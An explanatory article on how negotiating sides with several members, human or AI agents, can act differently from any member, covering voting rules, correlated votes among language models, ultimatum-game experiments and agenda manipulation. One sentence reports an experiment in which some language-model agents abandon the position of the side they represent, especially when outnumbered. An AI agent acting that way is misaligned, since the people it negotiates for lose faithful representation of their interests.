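# How a negotiating side made of many agents can behave differently from any of its members

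## What it means for a side to act differently from its members

In bargaining, two or more parties look for terms that each prefers to having no deal. Most bargaining theory treats each party as one decision-maker with one set of preferences, but many real parties have several members, such as a married couple buying a car, three siblings selling a cottage they inherited, or twenty-seven governments signing one trade agreement. The members have to combine their judgements into a single offer, or a single yes or no, and the result can differ from what any of them would have chosen alone.

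From here on, a *side* is all the agents who share one position in a deal, such as the siblings. A *member* is one agent on a side, human or software. The *counterpart* is the party the side negotiates with.

### Offers, reservation values and the room for a deal

When a seller and a buyer negotiate over a cottage, an offer is a proposed set of terms. The other party can accept it, refuse it or make a counter-offer, unless it is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which rules out a counter-offer. If the talks fail, the seller keeps the cottage or finds another buyer, and the buyer goes on looking. What each party gets without a deal is the *disagreement point*. It determines the party's *reservation value*, the worst terms the party would accept rather than have no deal. If the seller can get €70,000 elsewhere, the seller has no reason to take less here. If the buyer would pay up to €95,000, every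 price between €70,000 and €95,000 suits both, and they haggle over where in that range to settle. If the buyer's limit is €65,000, no price suits both, and they should walk away.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) puts these ideas into symbols to test how well large language models negotiate. Party *i* values an agreement ω at u_i(ω) and can secure b_i by walking away, so its surplus from the agreement is u_i(ω) − b_i. The range of possible deals contains every agreement that gives all parties a positive surplus, and it can be empty. When price is the only issue, the buyer loses whatever the seller gains. With several issues, the total surplus can grow because the parties can trade. For example, an employer who cares little about the start date can let the candidate choose it in return for a lower salary. A *package* is a full set of terms, one for each issue.

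All of this gives each party one valuation and one fallback. A side with three members has three valuations and perhaps three fallbacks, so it has no reservation value of its own until a *decision rule* supplies one. A decision rule is the procedure that turns the members' votes or demands into the side's action.

### Sides with several members

*The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) cites the eleven unions that bargain jointly with General Electric and the ten American rail unions that formed a coalition in 2019. More than thirty railroads bargained jointly against the rail coalition, and the dispute ended only in December 2022, after the president and Congress stepped in. Members of such a coalition want different things. A union with a large strike fund can hold out, while one with an empty fund needs a settlement soon. Creditors voting on an insolvent company's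 repayment plan also have different interests, since some hold collateral and others will get almost nothing if the company closes.

A side can reject a deal that its own negotiators accepted if its decision rule gives members the final vote. In Oregon, OPB's *Portland and striking city union leaders reach tentative agreement* (2026) reported a settlement on 1 December that union leaders had accepted but members still had to vote on. A day later, OPB's *Portland union rejects deal, continuing longest strike in city history* (2026) reported that members had rejected it, with about 83 per cent voting against.

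The European Union uses more than one decision rule even within a single negotiation. Its trade deal with the South American bloc Mercosur needed a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. In January 2026, 21 governments with 68.8 per cent of the population voted yes, five voted no and Belgium abstained, according to Romano's *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven* (2026). A wider partnership agreement with Mercosur, which adds political cooperation to the trade terms, cannot fully enter into force until every member state ratifies it. The trade part needs no national ratification, according to *EU-Mercosur*, a notice from the Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). Although Poland voted no, the trade terms have applied provisionally since 1 May 2026. Poland has asked the Court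 of Justice (2026) to annul the decision that allowed this, and in September the Court's vice-president declined to suspend that decision while the case is pending.

Software agents can form a side too. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) defines a negotiation team as two or more interdependent agents that join as a single negotiating party because they share an interest in the negotiation. In its example, a group of travellers wants to go on holiday together, but they disagree about most of the details. Each traveller has an agent that represents their preferences about cities, hotels, length of stay and budget, and the agents together negotiate one trip with a travel company.

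Most AI negotiators so far have represented one person each. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each had an agent, built on the company's Claude model, that bought and sold belongings for them in an office marketplace. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to sign off. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) calls an agent with that freedom a "delegate". Every side in *Project Deal* had one member, so no agent needed a teammate's consent. If three colleagues had jointly owned a bicycle and each sent an agent to sell it, someone would have had to decide whether two agents could sell it over the third's objection.

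*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) presents a working sales team of three language-model agents. One focuses on the product's value and on securing a short meeting, one on technical depth, and one on saving a busy executive's time. Each agent drafts a message to the customer, reviews the drafts, and votes for one. Even a team this small needs more than a vote count to choose a message, because each of the three drafts can receive one vote.

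### Three co-owners and an offer of 90

Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara own a cottage together. Anna would sell it for 60 or more, Boris for 80 or more, and Clara for 100 or more. A buyer offers 90, and each owner votes to sell if the price reaches their reservation value. Anna and Boris vote yes and Clara votes no. Given these votes, whether the side accepts the offer depends only on the rule it uses to combine them.

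| Decision rule | Yes votes needed | Lowest price the side accepts | Answer to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to accept | 3 | 100, Clara's value | No |
| Majority | 2 | 80, Boris's value | Yes |
| Unanimity to reject | 1 | 60, Anna's value | Yes |

When a side is selling and only the price is in question, its voting rule determines which member's reservation value the whole side uses. Under unanimity to accept, an offer passes only if every member votes for it, so the side behaves like its toughest member. Under majority rule, it behaves like its median member. Under unanimity to reject, an offer passes unless every member votes against it, so the side sells as readily as its most willing member. In general, if the rule requires *k* yes votes, the lowest price the side will accept is the *k*-th lowest reservation value among its members.

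The same logic applies to weighted votes. As the terms improve, more members support the deal, and the side's answer changes from no to yes when one particular member does. For the Mercosur deal, that member was Italy. The text had failed to reach a qualified majority in December 2025, and The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks* describes the budgetary and regulatory changes that the president of the European Commission then proposed to win Italy over. Italy has about 13 per cent of the Union's population, and without it the other twenty governments in favour would have represented roughly 56 per cent, short of the 65 per cent they needed.

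### Two claims that are easy to confuse

"The group acted differently from its members" can mean that the side differed from its *typical* member. If we treat Boris, the middle co-owner, as typical, this happens whenever the cottage owners need unanimity to accept and the offer is 90. Boris alone would sell, but the side refuses. The phrase can also mean that the side did what *no* member would have done, such as refusing an offer that each would have accepted or signing a package that each would have turned down. This second claim is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not establish it.

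In the cottage example, the stronger claim is never true, because at least one owner would always have given the same answer alone as the side gives. If the side accepts a price, at least one owner voted yes and would have accepted it alone. If the side refuses, at least one owner voted no, since a unanimous yes passes under every rule in the table, and that owner would have refused alone. When the side refuses a price of 90 under unanimity to accept, that owner is Clara.

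The proof assumes that there is one issue, that the owners' reservation values stay fixed, and that the side acts by counting votes on the offer itself. Real negotiations often break these conditions. Each of the following changes lets the side act differently from its members.

The owners may also have to negotiate a moving date and a list of repairs as well as the price. If they vote on whole packages, at least one owner agrees with each answer, but possibly no owner agrees with all of them. For example, a majority made up of Anna and Boris might accept one package, Boris and Clara a second, and Anna and Clara a third, although no owner would have accepted all three. If they vote on each term separately, they can even end up with a package that every one of them dislikes.

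*Private information.* Suppose the three owners care only about what the cottage is worth. They all know it is worth at least 75, and each has heard a different piece of local news, unknown to the others, that adds 10. Each alone values it at 85 and would accept an offer of 90. Once they share their news, they value it at 105 and sensibly refuse 90.

A side can act differently from its members when they make decisions separately. Suppose the three owners of a cottage each set a price for their one-third share without consulting the others, and each asks for 40. A buyer willing to pay 110 for the cottage leaves because it costs 120. Any one of the owners would have accepted 110 if they had controlled the whole sale.

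The proof assumed that Anna votes in the group exactly as she would decide alone. If sharing the decision makes all three owners hold out for more, they can turn down a price of 100 that each would have accepted as sole owner.

If a side averages its members' reservation values instead of voting, its behavior differs from theirs in a milder way. With values of 60, 80 and 130, the side would refuse any offer below 90, a threshold none of its members chose, but its answer to any one offer would still match some member's.

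### Three sources of difference

One source of difference between a side and its members is the decision rule, which combines the members' choices. The result can differ from a given member's choice even when everyone's preferences and the counterpart's offer stay the same. The table above isolates this effect. Settling a deal term by term and letting members make their demands separately belong in the same category, because they are also ways of combining several choices.

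The counterpart is another source of difference, because it can adapt to the group it faces. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 120, knows all three reservation values and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer offers 60 if Anna is the sole owner, 80 if there are three owners under majority rule, and 100 if all three must accept. Under unanimity, Anna receives a share of 100 because Clara must also agree, although Anna herself has not changed. Anesi and Buisseret credit the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti with the general point that a unanimity rule in effect lets the most aggressive member set the group's posture, and that the group can gain from this. The group can also lose, since the same rule would prevent the sale if the buyer's limit were 95.

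The members themselves can also change. In Anesi and Buisseret's model, a group makes repeated offers to an outsider without knowing how much the outsider needs to be paid. A member who expects to lose some later votes wants a tougher offer now than she would make alone, because the outsider's reply reveals information that leaves the group with less to disagree about. Every member has this incentive, so the whole group bargains harder. Software agents can shift in the opposite direction. In a bargaining experiment in *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), one group of language-model agents pushes a value up and another pushes it down for six rounds. Some agents abandon their own side's position, and agents on a badly outnumbered side are more likely to do so.

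In a real dispute, the three sources mix. For example, we cannot tell from the Portland vote alone whether the union's leaders misjudged what members had wanted all along or whether a long strike had hardened the members. One way for an experimenter to separate the sources is to fix the offer, ask each member for an answer in isolation, and calculate the side's answer by applying the decision rule to theirs. This is a *non-interacting team*, and any difference between its answer and one member's answer comes from the rule. If the members then talk or observe one another before the side acts, they form an *interacting team*, and any change in their votes comes from a change in the members themselves. To measure how the counterpart adapts, the experimenter lets it choose its offer and varies whether it believes it faces one person or several.

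Writers on groups of AI agents often describe such differences as "emergent". Here the word means a property of the side that testing one member would not show, and it does not imply a group mind or behaviour that nobody could explain. The refusal of 90 is emergent in this sense for someone who has interviewed only Boris, though anyone who has interviewed all three owners and read the rule can predict it.

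*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case from outside bargaining. Language-model agents met in random pairs, each chose one of two words, and both scored points if the words matched. Each agent remembered its recent encounters. Agents built on four different models began with almost the same slight leanings between "her" and "his", yet groups of 24 agents converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. Testing one agent with an empty memory from each model would have missed this divergence, because it came from how agents responded to what the others had done. Flint and colleagues could still reproduce the behaviour of whole groups from a table that listed, for every possible memory, how likely a single agent was to choose each word.

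## How the voting rule changes what the side accepts

In the cottage example, we assumed that we knew each owner's reservation value. A buyer seldom knows these values and can at best estimate how likely an owner is to refuse a given price. If each member refuses an offer with probability P, we can calculate how often the whole side refuses it under each decision rule.

### Three members who vote independently

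Suppose three members vote without consulting one another, and each refuses with probability P. If rejection must be unanimous, the side refuses only when all three members refuse, which happens with probability P³. If acceptance must be unanimous, a single refusal is enough. All three members accept with probability (1 − P)³, so the side refuses with probability 1 − (1 − P)³. Under majority rule, the side refuses if two or three members do. Exactly two refuse with probability 3P²(1 − P), since any of the three can be the one who accepts, and all three refuse with probability P³, for a total of 3P² − 2P³.

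| Chance that one member refuses | Unanimity to reject | Majority | Unanimity to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 75% | 42.2% | 84.4% | 98.4% |

When each of the three members has a 25% chance of refusing an offer (P = 25%), the side refuses it one time in 64 if rejection must be unanimous and more than half the time if acceptance must be unanimous. Majority rule amplifies the members' leaning, so the side refuses less often than a single member would when each is more likely to accept, and more often when each is more likely to refuse.

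The contrast between voting rules is sharper for larger sides. With n members, the side refuses with probability Pⁿ under unanimity to reject and 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ under unanimity to accept. Suppose a coalition of eleven unions, like the one that bargains with General Electric, votes on an offer that each union has a 25 per cent chance of refusing. If all eleven must consent, the coalition refuses about 96 per cent of the time. Under majority rule it refuses about 3 per cent of the time, and if rejection requires all eleven to refuse, it refuses about once in four million times.

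### The same effect in prices

As in the cottage example, a selling side that needs k yes votes holds out for its members' k-th lowest reservation value. In statistics, this is called the k-th *order statistic*. If the n members' values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the k-th lowest averages k/(n + 1), because the n values divide the range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and k of those gaps lie below the k-th lowest value.

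For three owners whose reservation values fall anywhere between €60,000 and €100,000, the side's lowest acceptable price averages €70,000 under unanimity to reject, €80,000 under majority rule and €90,000 under unanimity to accept. With nine owners, the averages are €64,000, €80,000 and €96,000. Adding owners widens the gap between the two unanimity averages but leaves the majority average the same as for a single owner. Under majority rule, adding owners also makes the side's lowest acceptable price more predictable, as its standard deviation falls from about €11,500 with one owner to about €8,900 with three and €6,000 with nine.

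In *On the Impact of Quotas and Decision Rules in Ultimatum Collective Bargaining* (2015), Feicht, Grimm and colleagues use the term "critical responder" for the member whose consent decides whether the side accepts an offer. In their model, members differ in how much they dislike unequal divisions rather than in the price they want, but the same reasoning applies. If all three must agree, the proposer has to satisfy the one who dislikes inequality most.

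### Members who think alike

The formulas assume that members vote independently. This assumption fails if members share information, habits or training. In the extreme case, the members are copies that always vote alike, so the side refuses with the same probability P as a single member, whatever the voting rule.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, gives a formula for the cases in between. In Zhang's model, the members share a probability that varies from one decision to the next, as it would if some offers struck everyone as bad. They vote independently once that probability is set. The more it varies, the higher the correlation ρ between any two members' votes, from 0 for independent members to 1 for identical ones. Zhang uses the model to calculate how often a majority is right, but it works equally well for refusals. The probability that a majority of three refuses is

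P(P + ρ(1 − P))(3 − 2P + ρ(2P − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

This equals 3P² − 2P³ when ρ = 0 and P when ρ = 1. The same model also yields values for the two unanimity rules. With P = 25%, the side refuses this often:

| Decision rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to reject | 1.6% | 11.7% | 22.2% | 25% |
| Majority | 15.6% | 23.4% | 25.0% | 25% |
| Unanimity to accept | 57.8% | 39.8% | 27.8% | 25% |

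Switching from the most lenient rule to the strictest raises the refusal rate by 56 percentage points when members are independent, but by only 6 when ρ = 0.9.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, connect correlation to order statistics by splitting each member's judgement into a part common to all members and an individual part. The common part shifts every judgement equally, so the voting rule cannot affect it. The rule only selects among the individual parts, which shrink in proportion to √(1 − ρ) as the correlation ρ between judgements rises.

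Li and Hai estimated these correlations from 174,384 approve-or-reject votes by 28 language models, which checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.6. In Li and Hai's basic model, the strictest and most lenient rules are 40 per cent as far apart at ρ = 0.84 as they would be with independent members, and 63 per cent as far apart at ρ = 0.6. So copies of one AI model usually behave almost like a single member, and the voting rule has more effect when the side uses a mixture of models.

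Other measurements support this. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition mathematics, treats N attempts with correlation ρ as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two estimates correlated at 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the formula, thirty estimates from the same model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

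Models from different companies can still vote alike. Zhang collected daily calls to buy or sell large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying it 97 per cent of the time. Their majority was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the average single model. Zhang puts the correlation of their errors at 0.96, but models that make the same call are right or wrong together, so this figure partly restates their agreement.

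All of these tasks have right answers, whereas a vote on an offer also depends on what the member wants. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, has more direct evidence from the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Bin Tareaf gave small open-weight models fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. One model accepted in all 540 games, even when offered 10 points in a version where refusing would have earned it 40. Two others refused essentially every offer in the ordinary game. Three copies of any one of these models would give the same answer under every voting rule, because the formulas all agree when P is 0 or 1. But a side of the accepting model and the two refusing ones would accept if rejection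 had to be unanimous, and refuse under majority rule.

Copies of a model can also vote differently because they represent different people. If three copies negotiate for Anna, Boris and Clara, and each has its owner's reservation value, they should split two to one over an offer of 90, just as the owners did. Correlation between the copies matters more when the owners leave a judgement to them, such as whether the buyer is likely to raise the offer. Giving the copies different instructions may not help much in that case. *Model Capability Dominates* concludes that using a different reasoning strategy for each attempt at a problem, to make the errors less alike, does not work.

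The voting rule still matters in committees whose members are only partly alike. Li and Hai set each committee's voting threshold according to the losses from approving a bad case and from rejecting a good one. On new cases, this cut total losses by about 16 per cent compared with majority voting. Roughly four-fifths of the reduction came from matching the threshold to the losses from each kind of error, and the rest from accounting for correlation.

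### Testing the rules on people

Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour (2011), in *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining*, tested these predictions with students at a university in Mexico City. The students played the ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. In one version, a single proposer faced a single responder. In the other three, a group of three proposers faced a group of three responders. The responders voted under a different rule in each of these three versions: unanimity to accept, majority rule or unanimity to reject.

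Each proposer in a group typed an offer, and the computer sent one of the three at random. The responders then voted without contact or knowing who else was in their group. The groups were close to non-interacting teams, although both sides learned after each round how many responders had voted each way. After two practice rounds, the students played ten rounds for money, with new groups each time. Each member earned 2.6 pesos for every point the group won, so an offer was worth the same to a person in a group as to a person alone.

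If people vote in a group as they would alone, individual votes should be the same in all four versions and only the groups' answers should differ. The results fit this. Individual votes on offers of the same size showed no detectable difference (joint test, p = 0.82). Groups refused significantly more often than lone responders under unanimity to accept, and significantly less often under unanimity to reject. Refusals by majority groups did not differ significantly from those by lone responders. One sentence in the article reports an 8 per cent increase in refusals under unanimity to reject, but the estimated coefficient is negative, so this should be a decrease.

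We can check the formulas more directly against the published counts. In the table below, P is the share of individual votes to refuse. The table compares how often the groups would have refused if members had voted independently with how often they actually refused.

| Offer and rule | Individual votes to refuse | Group refusals, predicted | Group refusals, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–34, unanimity to reject | 54% | 16% | 16% (3 of 19) |
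| 30–34, majority | 24% | 15% | 20% (3 of 15) |
| 30–34, unanimity to accept | 40% | 78% | 80% (12 of 15) |
| 35–39, unanimity to reject | 25% | 2% | 14% (4 of 28) |
| 35–39, majority | 32% | 24% | 33% (10 of 30) |
| 35–39, unanimity to accept | 21% | 50% | 46% (6 of 13) |

The formula's predictions are accurate for offers of 30 to 34. For offers of 35 to 39, every observed figure is closer to the individual rate than the formula predicts, as we would expect if votes were correlated. Part of the reason may be that this range mixes offers of 35 with offers of 39, and all three members of a group saw the same offer. With so few groups in each row, chance could also explain the gaps.

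The p-value of 0.82 is weaker evidence than it may seem that individuals voted the same way under every rule. For offers of 30 to 34, the share of individual votes to refuse ranged from 13 per cent among lone responders to 54 per cent under unanimity to reject. Many of these votes came from the same people, so the raw percentages exaggerate the amount of evidence. The main analysis adjusts for this, but its estimates are imprecise. For unanimity to accept, they are compatible with a member's odds of voting to refuse being anywhere from about 0.6 to 6 times those of a lone responder.

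The researchers found no significant difference between the rules in individual votes or in group refusals when they analyzed only the first round or only the last. But the rule must affect at least one of these, because if individuals vote the same way under each rule, their groups must refuse at different rates. The researchers concluded that one round gave them too little data, so they pooled all ten rounds.

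The published counts also contain an error. Under unanimity to reject, they list nine group refusals of offers between 45 and 49, but responders cast only three votes against such offers, enough for at most one unanimous refusal. Groups under this rule therefore refused about 9 or 10 per cent of all offers, not the 15.3 per cent given in the article. Groups refused 18.2 per cent under majority rule and 29.3 per cent under unanimity to accept.

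### What the proposers offered

If proposers understand the rule, they should adjust their offers to it. Offering an extra point reduces the proposer's share equally under every rule, but it improves the chance of acceptance by different amounts. In the model of Elbittar and colleagues, the proportional improvement under unanimity to accept is three times as large as with a lone responder. If P is the chance that a lone responder refuses the offer, the improvement is 6P/(1 + 2P) times as large under majority rule and 3P²/(1 + P + P²) times as large under unanimity to reject. The last multiplier is always less than 1. Proposers should therefore offer the most under unanimity to accept and the least under unanimity to reject. The multiplier for majority rule is 1 when P is 25 per cent, so proposers should offer a majority group more than a lone responder if their usual offer carries a higher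 risk of refusal than that, and less if the risk is lower.

The average offers followed this ranking: 44 points under unanimity to accept, 40 under majority rule, 40 to lone responders and 38 under unanimity to reject. The researchers estimated that unanimity to accept raised offers by 3.7 points, a statistically significant effect. This estimate leaves out three students who apparently confused the points they offered with the points they kept. With those students included, the effect was significant only at the 6 per cent level.

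When rejecting an offer required a unanimous vote, proposers started with offers no lower than those made to one person, but cut them by about 0.6 points more per round, which puts their offers about 4.6 points lower by the tenth round. The researchers suggest that an unusual number of refusals in the early rounds made these proposers cautious.

Another 24 proposers played against both lone responders and majority groups. Those who offered little to one person tended to offer more to a group, and those who offered a lot tended to offer less. The researchers took this as support for their model, but there are two reasons to doubt that. Offers vary by chance, so people with unusually low or high averages in one game will tend to be closer to the middle in the other even if the voting rule has no effect. The model also predicts that proposers will switch from raising offers to lowering them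 at the point where a lone responder has a 25 per cent chance of refusing. The fitted line puts the switch at about 44 points, but lone responders refused offers of 40 to 44 only 7 per cent of the time. To fit the model, proposers would have had to overestimate the risk of refusal considerably.

An earlier study, *Ultimatum Bargaining with a Group* (Messick, Moore and Bazerman, 1997), found that proposers largely ignored the voting rule. In its three experiments, one person made an offer to a committee of five. If each member had a 25 per cent chance of refusing, the committee would refuse 76 per cent of the time when acceptance had to be unanimous, and 0.1 per cent of the time when refusal had to be unanimous. Even so, the rule had no effect on offers in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers made the rule and its implications more obvious, but people still did not make the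 offers that would have earned them the most. In the third, the researchers traced this to insensitivity to the rule and difficulty in reasoning about what other people think. Elbittar and colleagues consider the lack of a difference inconclusive because the study had few observations.

Experience may explain some of the disagreement. The participants in Messick and colleagues' study played only once. In Grosskopf's (2003) *Reinforcement and Directional Learning in the Ultimatum Game with Responder Competition*, people played repeatedly, with one proposer facing three responders under what Elbittar and colleagues describe as unanimity to reject. Proposers at first demanded about as much as they did from one responder, but their demands became significantly higher over the rounds. Grosskopf attributes this to *directional learning*, in which people adjust each choice in the direction that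 would have worked better in the previous round. The falling offers under unanimity to reject in Mexico City fit this pattern.

A strict voting rule need not lead to more refusals, because proposers can adapt to it. Feicht and colleagues had a proposer share €100 with two groups of three people, and a committee of three voted on the division. When the committee had to be unanimous, it accepted 62.5 per cent of proposals if its members all came from one group, and every proposal if it included both groups. Proposers who faced this mixed committee kept 27 per cent on average, compared with roughly a third in the other versions, and offered the two groups nearly equal shares.

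The committees drawn from one group refused very different proposals. Some of these proposals gave the proposer more than half the money, some gave the unrepresented group nothing, and others treated both groups equally and left the proposer with little. When a deal divides money among several parties, members who oppose it may want opposite changes. Members can then no longer be ranked from most willing to toughest, so no single member's reservation value determines what the side will accept.

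## How settling terms one by one produces a deal nobody wants

When members with fixed preferences vote directly on a single-issue offer, their side always gives an answer that at least one of them would have given alone. This is no longer guaranteed when a deal has several terms and the members vote on each one separately.

### Three changes to a rental contract

Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara have kept the cottage, and an agency rents it out for them every spring. The agency proposes three changes to the contract: renting the cottage out in July as well, letting guests bring dogs, and replacing the old furniture. Each change would earn the owners more money, but Anna spends July at the cottage, Boris is allergic to dogs, and Clara grew up with the furniture. If the owners reject all three changes, the present contract continues, which we count as 0 for everyone.

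| Change | Anna | Boris | Clara | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in July | −3 | +1 | +1 | 2–1 |
| Allowing dogs | +1 | −3 | +1 | 2–1 |
| Replacing the furniture | +1 | +1 | −3 | 2–1 |
| All three changes | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0–3 |

Under each of the three changes, one owner loses 3 and the other two gain 1 each, with a different owner losing each time. Every change therefore passes two to one, but together they leave each owner at -1, worse off than with no deal. This can happen because a vote counts how many owners gain from a change, but not how much each gains or loses. If the losing owner lost only 1 each time, the whole package would leave everyone at +1.

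Looking ahead does not help these owners. When they vote on July, they know that the other two changes will pass anyway, so Boris and Clara still gain by voting yes. Foresight can even do harm when members' wishes on one term depend on the others, as *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) shows. Ten yes-or-no terms, for example, allow 1,024 packages. For any side of at least 201 members, some sets of preferences lead far-sighted voters to a package they all like less than 969 of the others. Changing the order of the votes cannot always prevent this.

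Requiring unanimity on each term can instead block a package that everyone wants. In the version where each owner loses only 1 from the unwelcome change, all three would gain from the full package, but no change would pass because each has one opponent.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, consider rules that give every member an equal vote and work the same way for every term. They prove that any such rule can produce a package that everyone likes less than some alternative if there are three or more terms, or an even number of members. This can also happen when a mediator builds an offer term by term.

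Settling terms one by one by majority vote cannot produce a deal nobody wants if there are exactly two terms and an odd number of members. The majorities on the two terms then share at least one member, who gets their preferred result on both and cannot do better. With three terms, every member can lose on at least one, and if each cares enough about a term they lost, they will all prefer the opposite result on every term. *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion about elections that fill several seats one at a time.

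### Packages that lose to their opposites

Nobody in the cottage example voted for all three changes. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1998) describes this pattern in referendums, where the winning combination of answers can receive fewer votes than any other combination. A working version of the article gives a case with 13 voters and three offices, where the winning combination is the only one of the eight that nobody chose. This doesn't necessarily mean that voters dislike the result, because it may be everyone's second choice.

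In *Anscombe's paradox*, most voters disagree with most of the results. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three proposals. Two voters want all three proposals, and the others want only one each, all different. Every proposal passes three to two, but three of the five voters disagree with two of the three results. If those three care equally about each proposal, they would rather reverse every result. *Ostrogorski's paradox* is broader and includes any case in which the package chosen term by term loses a majority vote to some other package. The cottage contract is an extreme case of Anscombe's paradox, since all three owners prefer the opposite package.

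Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the members agree with the package, on average, on at least three-quarters of what they care about. The paradox requires more than half of them to agree with it on less than half of what matters to them, which puts the average below three-quarters even if everyone else agrees with it completely. This rule comes from Carl Wagner, and Baharav and colleagues extend it to members who give the terms different weights. In the cottage example, each owner puts three-fifths of their total weight on the change they don't want, so the average agreement is only 40 per cent. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites another result, which rules out the paradox when any two voters disagree on fewer than about 41 per cent of the issues. The cottage owners don't meet this condition either, because any two of them disagree on two of the three changes.

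### How a counterpart can use a majority cycle

Voting on whole packages does not remove the problem if the counterpart chooses which packages the members compare. Suppose the owners are selling the cottage after all, and the buyer has drawn up four packages, A, B, C and D. The owners rank them as follows, from best to worst:

| Owner | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Anna | A, B, D, C |
| Boris | B, D, C, A |
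| Clara | C, A, B, D |

The current draft is B, but the buyer likes D best, then C, then A, and B least. The buyer first proposes replacing B with A, and Anna and Clara agree. The buyer next proposes C, which Boris and Clara prefer to A, and finally D, which Anna and Boris prefer to C. The buyer then stops and signs. A majority approves each change, but all three owners prefer the original draft, B, to D.

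The four packages form a *majority cycle*: A beats B, C beats A, D beats C, and B beats D. The rental contract has a similar cycle. A majority would choose adding July over the present contract, July and dogs over July alone, and all three changes over July and dogs. Yet everyone prefers the present contract to all three changes. Voting term by term took the owners from the present contract to all three changes, one step short of completing the cycle and returning to the present contract.

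The buyer needs the cycle only because the owners already have B as a draft. If the owners' only alternative to D were no deal, and they all preferred D, the buyer could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of D.

### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that cycles are normal when a deal has two or more terms that can vary continuously, such as a price and a moving date. Each possible deal can be drawn as a point on a map, and each member prefers deals closer to their own ideal point. A deal that can survive a majority vote against every other almost never exists. With three members, it exists only if their ideal points lie on a straight line. When no such deal exists, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point on the map to any other.

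The cycle runs through every possible deal, so the counterpart does not have to find four packages that happen to form one. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to most other continuous preferences. The chain can even end at a deal that, like D, everyone likes less than some alternative.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions under which the counterpart has this power over the outcome. The counterpart must know every member's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, however different from one another. Members must accept any improvement, however slight, and vote on each proposal without considering what will follow. The side must also not compare the final winner with the status quo.

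Feld and colleagues also show that some chains would be impractically long. They measure disagreement with a circle called the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the ideal points on either side. For three members, this is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal points. If the yolk is small, a counterpart who wants to move the deal away from the centre has to make many proposals or make proposals that jump far across the map. The yolk is small when the members want similar deals or their ideal points lie nearly in a line.

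The members can also resist the outcome. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) point out in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that losers often introduce new options, change the rules or take the decision elsewhere. In the example, if any owner could propose B again after the vote for D, B would win three to nothing.

### Fixed agendas and far-sighted members

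Under a *fixed agenda*, the counterpart announces every proposal in advance, so members can work out where each vote will lead. Suppose the buyer must announce the sequence A, C, D, and the owners know one another's rankings. They can see that C would lose to D in the last vote, while A would beat D. Anna and Clara prefer A to D, so they keep A when the buyer proposes C, and the side ends with A instead of D. Boris, who likes A least, would have been better off with D. If the owners do not look ahead, they still end with D despite the fixed agenda.

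Foresight helps much less if the counterpart can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) prove that such a proposer, given enough rounds, always gets its favourite outcome if preferences are *manipulable*. Preferences are manipulable if, for every option except the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer. The buyer's preferences meet this condition because the buyer also likes each step from B to A to C to D.

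With one round left, the buyer can replace B with A, A with C, or C with D. Suppose two rounds are left and B is the draft. If the side accepts A now, the buyer replaces it with C in the last round. If the side refuses, B stays until the buyer replaces it with A in the last round. Boris and Clara prefer C to A, so they vote to accept A now. With three rounds left and B as the draft, accepting A leads to D and refusing leads to C. Anna and Boris prefer D to C, so they vote for A, and the side ends with D.

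Anna and Boris both prefer B, and together they could block every change. But they cannot rely on each other to do so, because Anna would choose A in a final vote between A and B.

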